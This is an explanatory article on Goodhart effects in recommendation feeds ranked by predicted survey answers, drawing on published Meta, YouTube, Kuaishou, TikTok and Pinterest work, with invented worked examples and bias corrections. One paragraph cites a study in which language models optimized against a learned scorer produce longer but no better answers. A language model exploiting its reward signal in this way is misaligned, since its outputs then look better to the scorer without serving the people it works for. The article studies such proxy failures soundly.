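# Goodhart effects when a feed is ranked by predicted survey answers about well-being

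## From a survey question to a ranked feed

Survey-based ranking orders the items in an online feed by predictions of how users would answer a question about them. A platform surveys a small share of its users, trains a model on their answers, and uses it to predict everyone else's. Facebook adopted the method in 2019. For example, it asks a person who has watched a video whether it was worth their time. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes how Facebook then looks for signs that go with a favourable answer, adds what it knows about the post (its type, who it comes from, how people have engaged with it), and predicts who else would find the post worthwhile.

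Goodhart effects, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, are the failures that can occur when a system selects for high values of a proxy and the proxy stops tracking what it stands for. A feed ranked by predicted survey answers relies on two proxies. The prediction stands in for the user's actual answer, which in turn stands in for some aspect of the user's well-being.

The terms "item-level survey" and "user-level survey" come from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. An item-level survey is a question to a user about one particular item, while a user-level survey is a question about the person's overall experience, attitude or life. Five of the seven platforms said they already used item-level surveys.

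The true answer, S, is the answer a given user would give about a given item if the platform asked and the user were willing to reply. Every pair of user and item has a true answer, but platforms see very few of them. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of the questionnaires get a click, which leaves less than one answer per ten thousand views. For the rest, the platform has only the predicted answer, Ŝ, an estimate of S that a model (the predictor) can produce for every user and item. Both answers are meant to indicate well-being, W, which is how well a person's life goes over time. For ranking, what matters is how much watching a particular item raises or lowers W.

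If all of this could go on one scale, the total error would split in two:

Ŝ − W = (Ŝ − S) + (S − W)

Suppose the predictor gives a video four stars for a viewer who would give it three, and its real worth to her is two. The prediction Ŝ is one star above her answer S, which is one star above the real worth W. A platform can measure the gap between Ŝ and S. YouTube wrote in a 2021 account of its recommendation system that it keeps some survey responses out of the training data and compares the predictions with them. The agreement can be weak. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. The gap between S and W is harder to check because no platform has a log of W, and predicting S more accurately does not narrow it.

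### The ranker and its value function

The ranker is the system that orders candidate items for a user. Shao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, describe the usual industrial arrangement, again at Kuaishou. Large models first estimate several things about each candidate, such as the chance of a click, the watch time and the chance of a like. A second step then fuses the estimates into one score, either by a hand-written formula (a weighted sum or product) or by another learned model. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of a typical ranker as a weighted sum, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments around it. This formula is the value function. In a simple version it looks like this:

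score = w₁ × pClick + w₂ × predicted minutes + w₃ × Ŝ

where pClick is the estimated probability that this user clicks on this item, and the w's are weights that the platform chooses.

A made-up example shows how the weight on Ŝ affects the ranking. Suppose w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.1 and w₃ is 2, with Ŝ on a scale from 0 to 1. Video A has a click probability of 0.6, a predicted watch time of four minutes and an Ŝ of 0.3, so it scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.6. Video B has a click probability of 0.4, a predicted watch time of three minutes and an Ŝ of 0.5, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.7 and ranks first. If the viewer's true answer for B is 0.4, B should have scored 1.5, and an error of 0.1 in Ŝ has put the wrong video first. If w₃ were 0.5, A would rank first with or without that error.

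The harm that a prediction error can do depends on how strongly the ranker favours high Ŝ, which is called optimization pressure. This pressure depends on the weight given to Ŝ and the number of candidates the ranker chooses from. In current practice the weight can be small. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a predicted answer about interest as one input to the "final value formula", where a high prediction modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it.

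People often say that a platform "maximizes" satisfaction, or engagement, or time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can mean four different things:

- A topline objective is a goal for a team or the whole company, such as revenue or the number of daily users.
- A holdback objective is a team goal, typically over six to twelve months. The platform keeps a group of users on the old system (the holdback) and compares everyone else with them.
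- A launch objective decides whether a new feature ships, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks.
- A value function objective is a term in the ranking formula itself.

Ŝ belongs to the last of these levels, and the others may use different measures. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a predicted survey answer to a Meta platform's ranking system and judging the change by a 14-day experiment on engagement, content quality and retention (whether and how often users come back). A company can therefore rank by survey answers but keep only the survey terms that bring people back, indirectly selecting for retention. A feed said to "optimize for satisfaction" may do so at only one level.

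### Goodhart's law

Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as optimization breaking the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it, and distinguishes four forms. The examples here are invented, for a feed that ranks by Ŝ.

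- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy selects for its errors too. Of a thousand candidate videos, the ten with the highest Ŝ include some that people would like and some that the predictor happens to overrate.
- Extremal: a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Viewers who came across one soothing video a day rated such videos highly, so the ranker fills the whole feed with them, and none of the collected answers came from a feed like that.
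- Causal: the platform itself intervenes and so cuts the link. Videos with end credits get better answers because careful makers tend to add credits. The platform then adds credits to every video automatically, and Ŝ goes up although the videos are no better.
- Adversarial: people with other goals exploit the proxy. Video makers discover that a tearful reunion in the last ten seconds raises the score, and they attach one to everything.

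The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimized against a learned scorer, gives a hypothetical example of the causal form in which nobody intervenes. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the scorer learns to favor length, and selecting by score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "causal" for interventions and would treat pure selection like this as regressional or extremal. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful.

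It would be a mistake to drop the regressional form here, though the complaint about it may be fair as history. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the one effect that no choice of inexact measure can avoid, and every predictor of survey answers is inexact. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the size of the effect then depends on how often very large errors occur. With normally distributed errors, the effect is very weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely good items. Goal and proxy then become negatively correlated among the top scores, so items with higher scores in that range tend to be worse.

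### From clicks to questions

Platforms turned to surveys because earlier proxies had failed in much this way. In 2011 YouTube noticed that a click did not mean that anyone had watched the video. A person looking for footage of a Wimbledon match would click on one promising thumbnail after another and find fans in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also spend hours on things they don't much value. An Arab News report, apparently from late 2017, quotes the YouTube engineer Jim McFadden, who had watched a David Foster Wallace commencement speech and realized that almost nothing in the company's data reflected how much he had liked it. He also worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and makeup tutorials were a waste.

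YouTube's remedy was to survey nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked them to place a video from the past week on a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". That January, YouTube launched a ranking feature built on the answers. It also put less emphasis on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people press for many reasons. (A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change to "focus on satisfaction" came in 2016.) According to the Arab News report, the company's chief goal remained viewing time, so here too the survey was a term in the value function and not the topline objective. By 2021 the survey used one to five stars, and YouTube counted only videos with four or five as "valued watchtime". In a conversation Search Engine Journal reported in 2025, a YouTube representative still listed survey responses among the signals the company uses to learn how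 viewers feel about the time they spend.

In the spring of 2019, Facebook began asking people which posts were worth their time. It used the answers to rank links that May and extended the practice to photos and videos in August. In July 2020 it announced that it would also use surveys to find posts that people did not want to see. Adweek's *Facebook Seeks More User Input for Its News Feed Ranking Process* reports that Facebook later also asked whether posts were inspirational.

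Jonathan Stray, one of the organizers of the 2024 workshop paper, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that a click is an ambiguous signal because nobody knows what the person experienced afterwards, and that one way to find out is to ask. In a 2018 passage that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that people engage more with posts that come closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. Surveys can also reach a more representative group of users than likes and comments, most of which come from a small fraction of users. A platform can show a survey to a random sample, although some of those people may not reply.

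### What the questions ask

The wording differs a good deal from platform to platform, and so does the quantity behind it.

| Question | Platform | What the answer reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Meta | value of the time just spent | Bakhshi and colleagues |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Facebook Reels | fit with interests | Meta |
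| How likely the viewer is to return for more such posts | Meta | intention to return | Bakhshi and colleagues |
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou | satisfaction at that moment | Li and colleagues |
| One to five stars | YouTube | satisfaction with the video | YouTube |
| From "one of the best" to "one of the worst" | YouTube | standing among recent videos | Arab News |
| "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Facebook | opinion about effects on others | Cunningham and colleagues |

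Each question has its own S. When Bakhshi and colleagues compared users' average answers within a type of content, the intention to return correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest match, so the questions overlap but aren't interchangeable. The answer options matter too. Workshop participants struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and content can easily qualify as "worth your time". One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

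None of these questions is about W. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, who led its work on recommendations, has described nights when he stayed up late watching random videos and could have been learning a language. Suppose that at one in the morning a viewer like this is asked the questions about a reel of old football highlights. He answers that he is satisfied with it, that it matches his interests a great deal, that it was mostly worth his time, and that he is very likely to come back for more. In the morning he is tired and wishes he had gone to bed. But his answers were honest, and a perfect predictor would reproduce them, so the ranker would put more highlights in his feed the following night.

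Timing is part of the difficulty. Meta surveys users right after the video and Kuaishou surveys them while it is still playing, before they have had time to regret watching. YouTube asks about the past week, which leaves time for second thoughts. But the man regrets the two hours he spent watching, and each video he watched in that time may still have been among the best he saw that week.

YouTube ran into a related problem with its first satisfaction survey. Viewers can be sincerely delighted by a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and Goodrow conceded that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". The company now demotes such videos regardless of survey answers. It has no comparable override for the late-night highlights, which are individually harmless.

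In a user-level survey, a platform can ask people how they feel about last night's session or how satisfied they are with their lives in general. But one answer about a week of viewing gives little indication of which of several hundred videos the platform should have ranked lower. Two platforms at the workshop said they use user-level satisfaction surveys to judge launches or to track progress against a holdback. To score a single video, platforms rely instead on item-level answers and predictions based on them.

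## How a few survey answers become a score for every item

At the rates Li and colleagues report for Kuaishou, a million video views yield fewer than a hundred survey answers, and someone who watches 200 videos a day answers, on average, less than one question every fifty days.

The answers are also spread thinly over the videos. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a week of logs from 9,756 people on a short-video platform, all of whom had responded to questionnaires. Even this unusually responsive group gave only 62,026 answers across the 381,150 videos in the logs, so at least five in six videos had no answer.

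A platform therefore has to score a video by predicting survey answers, not by averaging the ones it received. The predictor can apply what it learns from one user and video to others only through features they share. Some features describe the user (language, past activity), some describe the video (topic, age, creator), and some describe the pair, such as the estimated chance that this user will like this video. Platforms' published systems differ mainly in which features they use and how they incorporate the answers into the ranking.

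### A small model on top of the ranker

The main ranking model for Facebook Reels estimates how likely a viewer is to do various things with each candidate video. The User True Interest Survey model (UTIS), which Meta described in January 2026, adds a lightweight layer that predicts survey answers. To train it, Meta asks viewers a question about their interests in a random share of viewing sessions and reduces the five possible answers to two. The layer predicts the two-way answer from the main model's estimates and some new features about the content and the user's behaviour and interests. It gives every candidate a probability, which Meta calls the probability that the user is "satisfied" with the video, although the survey question is about interests.

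Meta compared UTIS with the heuristic rule that it had used before to guess whether a video matched someone's interests:

| Measure | Meaning | Heuristic | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | share of predicted matches that users called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | share of actual matches that the model found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

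Meta's post doesn't state what share of the answers counted as a match, but these three figures together imply about 39%. A rule that always predicted "no match" would then be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old heuristic and about eleven points less often than UTIS. Out of 1,000 videos, UTIS would label about 411 as matches, and viewers would disagree with about 151 of those labels. It would also miss about 133 of the 393 real matches.

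Meta tested UTIS online on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. The ratings are people's actual answers, so in this test a ranker that used Ŝ did raise S, at least among the people who replied. Meta also uses UTIS predictions as training labels for the models that pick candidate videos, so an error in Ŝ can keep a video from reaching the final ranking.

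Bakhshi and colleagues built a similar predictor at Meta for a different question, how likely the viewer is to return for more posts like this one. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

Ŝ = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the features, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. The features include the estimated probabilities of engagement actions, recent rates of engagement, facts about the content, the user's history with such content and signs of negative feedback. "Likely" and "very likely" count as 1, while "unlikely" and "very unlikely" count as 0. Bakhshi and colleagues left out the neutral answers because including them lowered the model's AUC by 2.3%. (AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly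 chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

The prediction then changes the video's ranking score by a simple rule:

- If Ŝ is above 0.76, the score goes up by a fixed amount.
- If Ŝ is between 0.38 and 0.76, nothing happens.
- If Ŝ is below 0.38, the score goes down in proportion to the shortfall. A video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28.

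At the upper threshold, 80% of the positive predictions were right, and at the lower threshold, 60% of the negative predictions were right. So about one in five boosts and two in five demotions are mistakes, although a video just under 0.38 loses very little. Because the boost is fixed, a video at 0.99 gains no more than one at 0.77, so there is no advantage in raising Ŝ further above the threshold.

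### What two-way answers leave out

Reducing five answer options to two makes sense when answers are scarce. People use the middle of a scale in different ways, and Meta says that merging the options removes some of this noise. But the predictor then estimates the chance that an answer is positive, and ranking videos by that chance can give a different order from ranking them by average rating. Suppose ten people would all give a cooking clip four stars, while nine of them would give a short film five stars and the tenth would give it two. The film has the higher average, 4.7 against 4.0. If four and five stars count as positive, however, a perfect predictor gives the clip a score of 1.0 and the film 0.9, so the clip ranks higher.

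Dropping the neutral answers instead makes the predictor estimate the chance of a positive answer among people who have an opinion either way. Imagine that out of 100 viewers of a travel video, 32 would say they were likely to return for more, 8 would say they were unlikely to, and 60 would be neutral. The video scores 32/40, or 0.80, and gets the boost. A chess video with 70 positive answers, 25 negative and 5 neutral scores 70/95, or about 0.74, and gets no boost, although more than twice as many viewers would say they were likely to return.

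The gain in AUC is also hard to interpret. Ambivalent viewers are difficult to predict, so if the test data excluded neutral answers, as the training data did, almost any model would have had a higher AUC. In live use, the predictor still has to score every video for these viewers, even though its training data included no examples of them.

TikTok groups survey answers differently. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe an in-feed survey with three options: "I like it", "Neither like nor dislike it" and "I don't like it". The predictor estimates the chance of the third answer and treats the other two as the same. This suits TikTok's aim of avoiding bad experiences, but it would be a poor guide to what people love, because a video that everyone feels neutral about would score the same as one that everyone likes.

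### One score for all viewers

Another way to deal with scarce answers is to predict one score per item, the same for every viewer, instead of each person's answer. *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys* (Kapil, Giemza and colleagues, 2025) describes such a predictor at the image-sharing site Pinterest. Pinterest took 1,000 images from each of five topics (art, beauty, crafts, home decor and women's fashion) and asked users, "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" At least ten people rated each image from 1 to 5, and their average rating became the predictor's target for that image.

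The predictor is a small neural network with 92,000 parameters. Its inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize what the image looks like, the text that goes with it and the boards on which people have saved it. Pinterest didn't train it to predict the average rating directly. It trained the network on pairs of images from the same topic, so that the image with the higher average would get the higher score by at least a certain margin:

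penalty = max(0, margin − (score of better image − score of worse image))

For example, if the margin is 0.2 and the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.1. Pinterest made the margin larger for images whose averages were more certain. Comparing images only within a topic stops the network from learning that home decor tends to get higher ratings than fashion, a real difference that doesn't indicate the quality of a particular picture.

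Each topic has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, or about 2.5 million across the five topics. Kapil and colleagues describe this as an expansion of the dataset. The pairs are useful for training, but they all come from the same 5,000 average ratings. If individual ratings vary by about one star, an average of ten ratings is typically off by about 0.3 stars. An image that ten people happened to overrate is rated too high in all 999 of its comparisons.

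On images Pinterest had kept out of training, more than 90% of predictions fell within one standard deviation of users' ratings. Online, Pinterest saw fewer sessions where people came across low-quality content and more where they found what they were looking for.

Kapil and colleagues argue that visual quality is subjective enough to need a survey but not so subjective that an average is meaningless. They concede that a single score per image wouldn't work for personal relevance. Even for visual quality, a single score suits art less well. Art had the most variable ratings of the five topics and made up most of both the top 200 and the bottom 200 images. The network also did better on art than on women's fashion, perhaps because images with very different averages are easy to rank. If most people love a style, its images will get a high Ŝ even for someone who hates it.

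### Training the ranker on the answers

Kuaishou has tried two ways of building personal predictions into the ranking model itself. For the earlier system, SAQRec, Zhang and colleagues first trained a satisfaction model on the real answers, correcting for how the platform and the users select what gets answered. They then used this model to estimate an answer for every other interaction in the logs, and trained the recommender on these estimates as if people had given them. Their data had about 6.5 million interactions and 62,026 real answers, so roughly 99% of the satisfaction labels were predictions. Later in training, SAQRec also mixes the recommender's own predictions into the labels, on the theory that by then they may be more accurate than the satisfaction model's.

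It is difficult to tell from the main offline test whether the filled-in answers are more accurate, because the test didn't measure how close they came to real ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how well SAQRec could pick out the next video a user clicked on from among 99 others chosen at random. SAQRec beat every rival, but it did slightly worse without the satisfaction labels, which shows that the labels help to predict clicks.

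Li and colleagues object that a satisfaction model trained in advance can't keep up with new answers. Their system, EASQ, trains the live ranker on questionnaire answers as they arrive. But thousands of clicks and watch times come in for every answer, and if all these signals adjust the same parameters, the answers have almost no effect. EASQ therefore gives the answers a separate path through the network.

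1. The main network turns the features x of a user and a video into an internal representation, h = W₀x. Alongside it, EASQ adds a small module that computes h′ = BAx. The module is an instance of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique for adjusting a large model with few new parameters. If W₀ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it has a million parameters, while an A and a B of rank 8 have 16,000 between them.
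2. The network then splits into a main branch and a satisfaction branch, and both receive the sum of h and h′. Clicks and watch times train the main branch and W₀ but leave the small module alone. Questionnaire answers train the satisfaction branch and the small module but, on this path, leave W₀ alone.
3. The satisfaction branch learns from pairs of videos. If one got a better answer than the other, the branch has to give it a higher Ŝ.
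4. A last step pulls the main branch towards the same preferences. It adapts direct preference optimization, a method that developers use to train language models on people's choices between two responses.

For a video with a better answer (+) and one with a worse answer (−), the loss in the last step is

−log σ(0.1 × [log(ŷ⁺/ŷ⁻) − log(Ŝ⁺/Ŝ⁻)])

where ŷ is the score from the main branch. The loss gets smaller as the main branch favours the better-answered video more strongly, and the satisfaction branch serves as the reference point.

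In live use, Kuaishou takes only ŷ. The satisfaction branch is used only in training, so the score has no separate Ŝ term for an engineer to reweight. Kuaishou sets the influence of the survey answers during training, through the weight on the last step. Li and colleagues found that raising this weight improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse.

They tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic, in two parts of the platform:

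| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Time in the app | +0.401% | +0.344% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Forwards | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The answers improved, and so did every measure of engagement. Li and colleagues take the longer watch time as a sign of "sustained user value rather than short-term behavioral optimization", but a week-long test can't distinguish between the two. Their offline test is more informative than SAQRec's because it measured how well each system ranked videos by the questionnaire answers. EASQ beat their reimplementation of SAQRec by 3.2% on average. When they removed one part of EASQ at a time, performance fell most without the small module.

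### How close the predictions come

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the survey answers, though some cases do better. This is still the only public figure for typical accuracy. A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for 4% of the variation in the answers. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, a ranker that picks the higher-scoring of two random videos will pick the one with the better answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

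Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in the answers, which no model can predict. People misclick, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some TikTok users may respond at random. Predictions that correlate weakly with single answers can therefore correlate better with what people would say on average. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model's accuracy varied by subject (between cats and politics, for example) and by user, so an overall figure may not describe any particular subject or group of users well.

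Newer results look better, but they come from different questions on different platforms, so they don't show that the field has moved from a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4. Meta's three figures for UTIS imply a correlation of about 0.41 between its two-way predictions and the two-way answers, against about 0.14 for the old heuristic. TikTok's basic satisfaction predictor had an AUC of 0.74, and improvements raised it to 0.77. Under standard assumptions, an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 if half of the answers are dislikes and less than 0.3 if a tenth are.

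TikTok's AUC also compares answers from different people, which can make a predictor look more useful than it is, because a ranker only has to order videos for one person at a time. Yu and colleagues report that the three most important features for their model were the user's language, region and device. If people in one country dislike videos more often than people in another, a model can get a respectable AUC by using the country, even if it can't predict which videos a given person would dislike. Yu and colleagues wanted to test the order of videos within each user's feed, but hardly anyone had answered about enough videos, so their evidence that the model can order videos for a single viewer comes from engagement. They used likes, shares and favourites as a substitute for satisfaction, and the model scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on that test.

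A predictor can also be right on average without telling videos apart. It is calibrated if the items it scores at x have an average true answer of x. Yu and colleagues checked only whether the average prediction matched the average answer, which is a weaker condition. For the satisfaction survey, the two were within about 6% of each other. A model could pass that check by giving every video the same score, close to the average answer.

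### Reweighted engagement

If a platform computes Ŝ largely from predicted clicks, likes and watch time, then ranking by Ŝ may just be ranking by engagement with different weights. For the simplest kind of predictor this is exactly true. Take a logistic regression with no inputs except engagement predictions:

Ŝ = σ(a × pClick + b × pLike + c × predicted minutes + d)

Because σ preserves order, sorting by Ŝ is the same as sorting by the weighted sum inside the brackets, which has the same form as an ordinary engagement ranking. Two videos with the same engagement predictions get the same Ŝ, even if the viewer would love one and regret the other. A more complicated model can combine the predictions in other ways, but it would still give these two videos the same score.

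The survey still affects the ranking, because the weights are fitted to its answers. Suppose an engagement ranker uses pClick + 0.1 × minutes. A clickbait video with a click probability of 0.6 and one predicted minute scores 0.7, and a plain-looking lecture with 0.35 and three minutes scores 0.65. Now suppose the survey shows that clicks are a weak predictor of whether people thought a video was worthwhile and minutes are a better one, so the fitted weights are 0.2 and 0.3. With the same predicted clicks and minutes, the clickbait now scores 0.42 and the lecture 0.97, so the lecture ranks higher. A weight can be negative if that kind of engagement tends to go with bad answers.

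A model can also use features of the content, which let it give different scores to videos that would get the same engagement. UTIS and the predictor from Bakhshi and colleagues both include some content features, TikTok's model uses features of users and videos, and Pinterest's doesn't use predicted clicks as an input. But these features can still reflect engagement, because embeddings are often learned from engagement data. SAQRec's satisfaction model, for example, uses fixed user and video embeddings from a previously trained recommender. If that recommender placed two videos close together because the same people click on them, the satisfaction model will have trouble telling them apart. Pinterest's embeddings include the boards on which people save an image, and saving is also a form of engagement.

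To measure how much the content features add, one could train the predictor with and without them and compare both versions on survey answers kept out of training. Meta's published comparison doesn't measure this, because it tested the predictor against a heuristic rule, not against a model fitted to the same answers from engagement predictions alone. The online results don't settle it either. In the experiment by Bakhshi and colleagues, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 percentage points and reported content by 1.36, while the like rate rose by only 0.169. These changes are welcome, but signs of negative feedback were among the predictor's inputs, and giving them more weight could have produced the same pattern without any survey.

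One finding seems to count strongly against the reweighting argument. Bakhshi and colleagues measured the mutual information between the answers about returning and each engagement signal, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was below 0.15 for every signal, and they conclude that the survey captures something that engagement largely misses. If they are right, the survey is worth having, but a predictor that depends on engagement signals will struggle to estimate the answers of people who were never asked. Both the value of asking and the difficulty of predicting increase as the answers differ more from engagement.

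But the figure of 0.15 is weaker evidence than it appears. For two normally distributed quantities, a mutual information of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the unit, so they are far from independent. Rare actions also have low mutual information with any survey answer. If people like 2% of the videos they watch, the mutual information between a like and the answer can't exceed about 0.14 bits, however well a like predicts the answer. The figures are also for one signal at a time, and several weak signals can be more informative together. The predictor uses estimated probabilities of engagement, which can be more informative than the actions themselves. Most videos get no like from a given viewer, but the viewer would probably react very differently to a video with an estimated 10% chance of a like than to one with a 0.1% chance.

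At Kuaishou, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that people who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they usually do, while satisfied people had engaged more. They present this as a sign that their questionnaire is valid, whereas Bakhshi and colleagues treat a weak link with engagement as a sign that theirs is valuable. Both can be right if the link is moderate. In that case, a predictor based on engagement will get many ordinary videos right, and its errors will be concentrated among videos whose survey answers don't fit their engagement. For example, a video that promises a secret and reveals it in the last second may hold people just as long as a good short film. If viewers also like the film more often, the predictor can pick up the difference. But if the two videos match on every signal it uses, disappointed viewers' answers about the first will lower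 both scores equally.

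## Who answers, and which items are asked about

Disappointed viewers can lower a video's score only if their answers reach the predictor. For that to happen, the ranker has to show them the video, the platform has to survey them about it, and they have to reply. The chance of getting an answer from a particular user about a particular video is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(shown) × P(surveyed, if shown) × P(replies, if surveyed)

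Each step filters the answers differently. The ranker may show a dance clip to half the users in a country but show a lecture on medieval bridges only to people who have watched similar lectures. The survey then collects no answers about the lecture from anyone else, so the predictor has to estimate their answers from those of enthusiasts.

Surveys also miss people who have left the platform, because the ranker can't show them anything. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 800 of whom are satisfied with what they watch. If 150 of the other 200 leave, the platform can survey only the remaining 850. The satisfied share rises from 80% to 94%, although the videos haven't improved.

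### Which views lead to a survey

At Kuaishou, the questionnaire appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds of a video or half its length. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that the answers would reflect a meaningful viewing experience. But the rule excludes people who swipe away immediately, probably including many of those who like the video least. Suppose the ranker shows a prank video to 100 people, 70 swipe away within three seconds, and 24 of the 30 who stay are satisfied. Even if all 30 replied, 80% of the answers would be favourable, though the video may have pleased only 24 of the 100 people who saw it.

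The 80% figure is correct for people who watch for a while, but the ranker has to choose a video before anyone knows who will stay. Multiplying by the estimated chance of staying would give 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A value function that instead adds Ŝ to the other terms gives the video the full 0.8, and only terms such as predicted watch time can lower its score.

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google recommender with a similar gap. Google surveys people about an item sampled from those they recently engaged with, which leaves out items they scrolled past. Pinterest selected images for its survey by visual quality itself and included only those of medium to high quality, so its predictor has to extrapolate to the worst images.

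At Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues showed their survey at random throughout the feed, whether the person had watched, engaged with or skipped the video. This brings in a wider range of reactions. But someone who skipped a video after one second can judge little more than its opening, unless they replay it from the thumbnail above the question. Surveying only people who kept watching would give better-informed answers but leave out the reactions of those who skipped.

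### Bias from unanswered surveys

Most people who see a survey ignore it, which does little harm if those who reply are typical of those who don't. Suppose a platform shows 10,000 surveys about one video, and half of the recipients would call themselves satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied people and 1% of the dissatisfied people reply, the platform gets 150 favourable answers and 50 unfavourable ones, so 75% of the replies are favourable.

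The size of the distortion follows a simple rule if one works with odds, the number of satisfied people divided by the number of dissatisfied ones:

observed odds = true odds × (response rate of the satisfied / response rate of the dissatisfied)

In the example, the true odds are 1 and the ratio of response rates is 3, so the observed odds are 3, which corresponds to 75% satisfied. If the ratio is 3 for every video, the videos stay in the right order. A video that satisfies 60% of people appears to satisfy 82% and still ranks above one that satisfies 50% and appears to satisfy 75%.

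Even this uniform bias affects a ranker that adds Ŝ to other terms. Videos that satisfy 10% and 20% of viewers appear to satisfy 25% and 43%, so the 10-point difference between them grows to 18 points. The difference between 50% and 60% shrinks to 7 points. Satisfaction therefore counts for more when the ranker compares two bad videos and for less when it compares two good ones.

When the ratio differs from video to video, the order itself can change. Suppose A is a repair tutorial and B is a comedian's clip:

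| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who are truly satisfied | 60% | 50% |
| Response rate of the satisfied | 2% | 3% |
| Response rate of the dissatisfied | 2% | 1% |
| Favourable answers | 120 | 150 |
| Unfavourable answers | 80 | 50 |
| Apparent satisfaction | 60% | 75% |

B ranks above A although more people like A. Perhaps the comedian's fans enjoy saying they liked the video, while people who didn't laugh skip the survey. The platform can't detect the problem from the response rates, because each video got 200 replies to 10,000 surveys.

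Whether a platform can correct such a bias depends on why the answers are missing. Answers are missing at random if the observed features account for every systematic difference between people who reply and people who don't. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, express this as a condition of independence. With Δ for whether a person replies and X for the observed features, it is:

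Δ ⊥ S | X

Answers are missing at random if, among people with the same recorded characteristics X, knowing whether someone replied gives no information about their true answer. Suppose teenagers reply less often than adults and are less satisfied on average. The answers are still missing at random if the teenagers who reply are as satisfied as those who don't, and likewise for adults. If satisfied teenagers reply more readily than dissatisfied ones, and nothing else the platform records explains the difference, the answers are missing not at random.

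### Inverse propensity weighting

The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to answers from people who seldom reply. If a person's response propensity is p, it counts their answer 1/p times. An answer from someone with a 1% propensity counts 100 times, and one from someone with a 3% propensity counts about 33 times. On average, each surveyed person then contributes p × 1/p = 1, as they would if everybody replied.

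Suppose half of the 10,000 surveys about a video go to followers of its creator and half to other people. The video satisfies 80% of the followers and 20% of the others, so the true average is 50%. Followers reply 3% of the time and the others 1%, whatever they thought of the video. The platform receives 120 favourable answers out of 150 from followers and 10 out of 50 from the others, so 65% of all answers are favourable. Weighting divides each group's favourable answers by its reply rate, which gives 120/0.03 + 10/0.01 = 5,000 satisfied people out of 10,000, or 50%.

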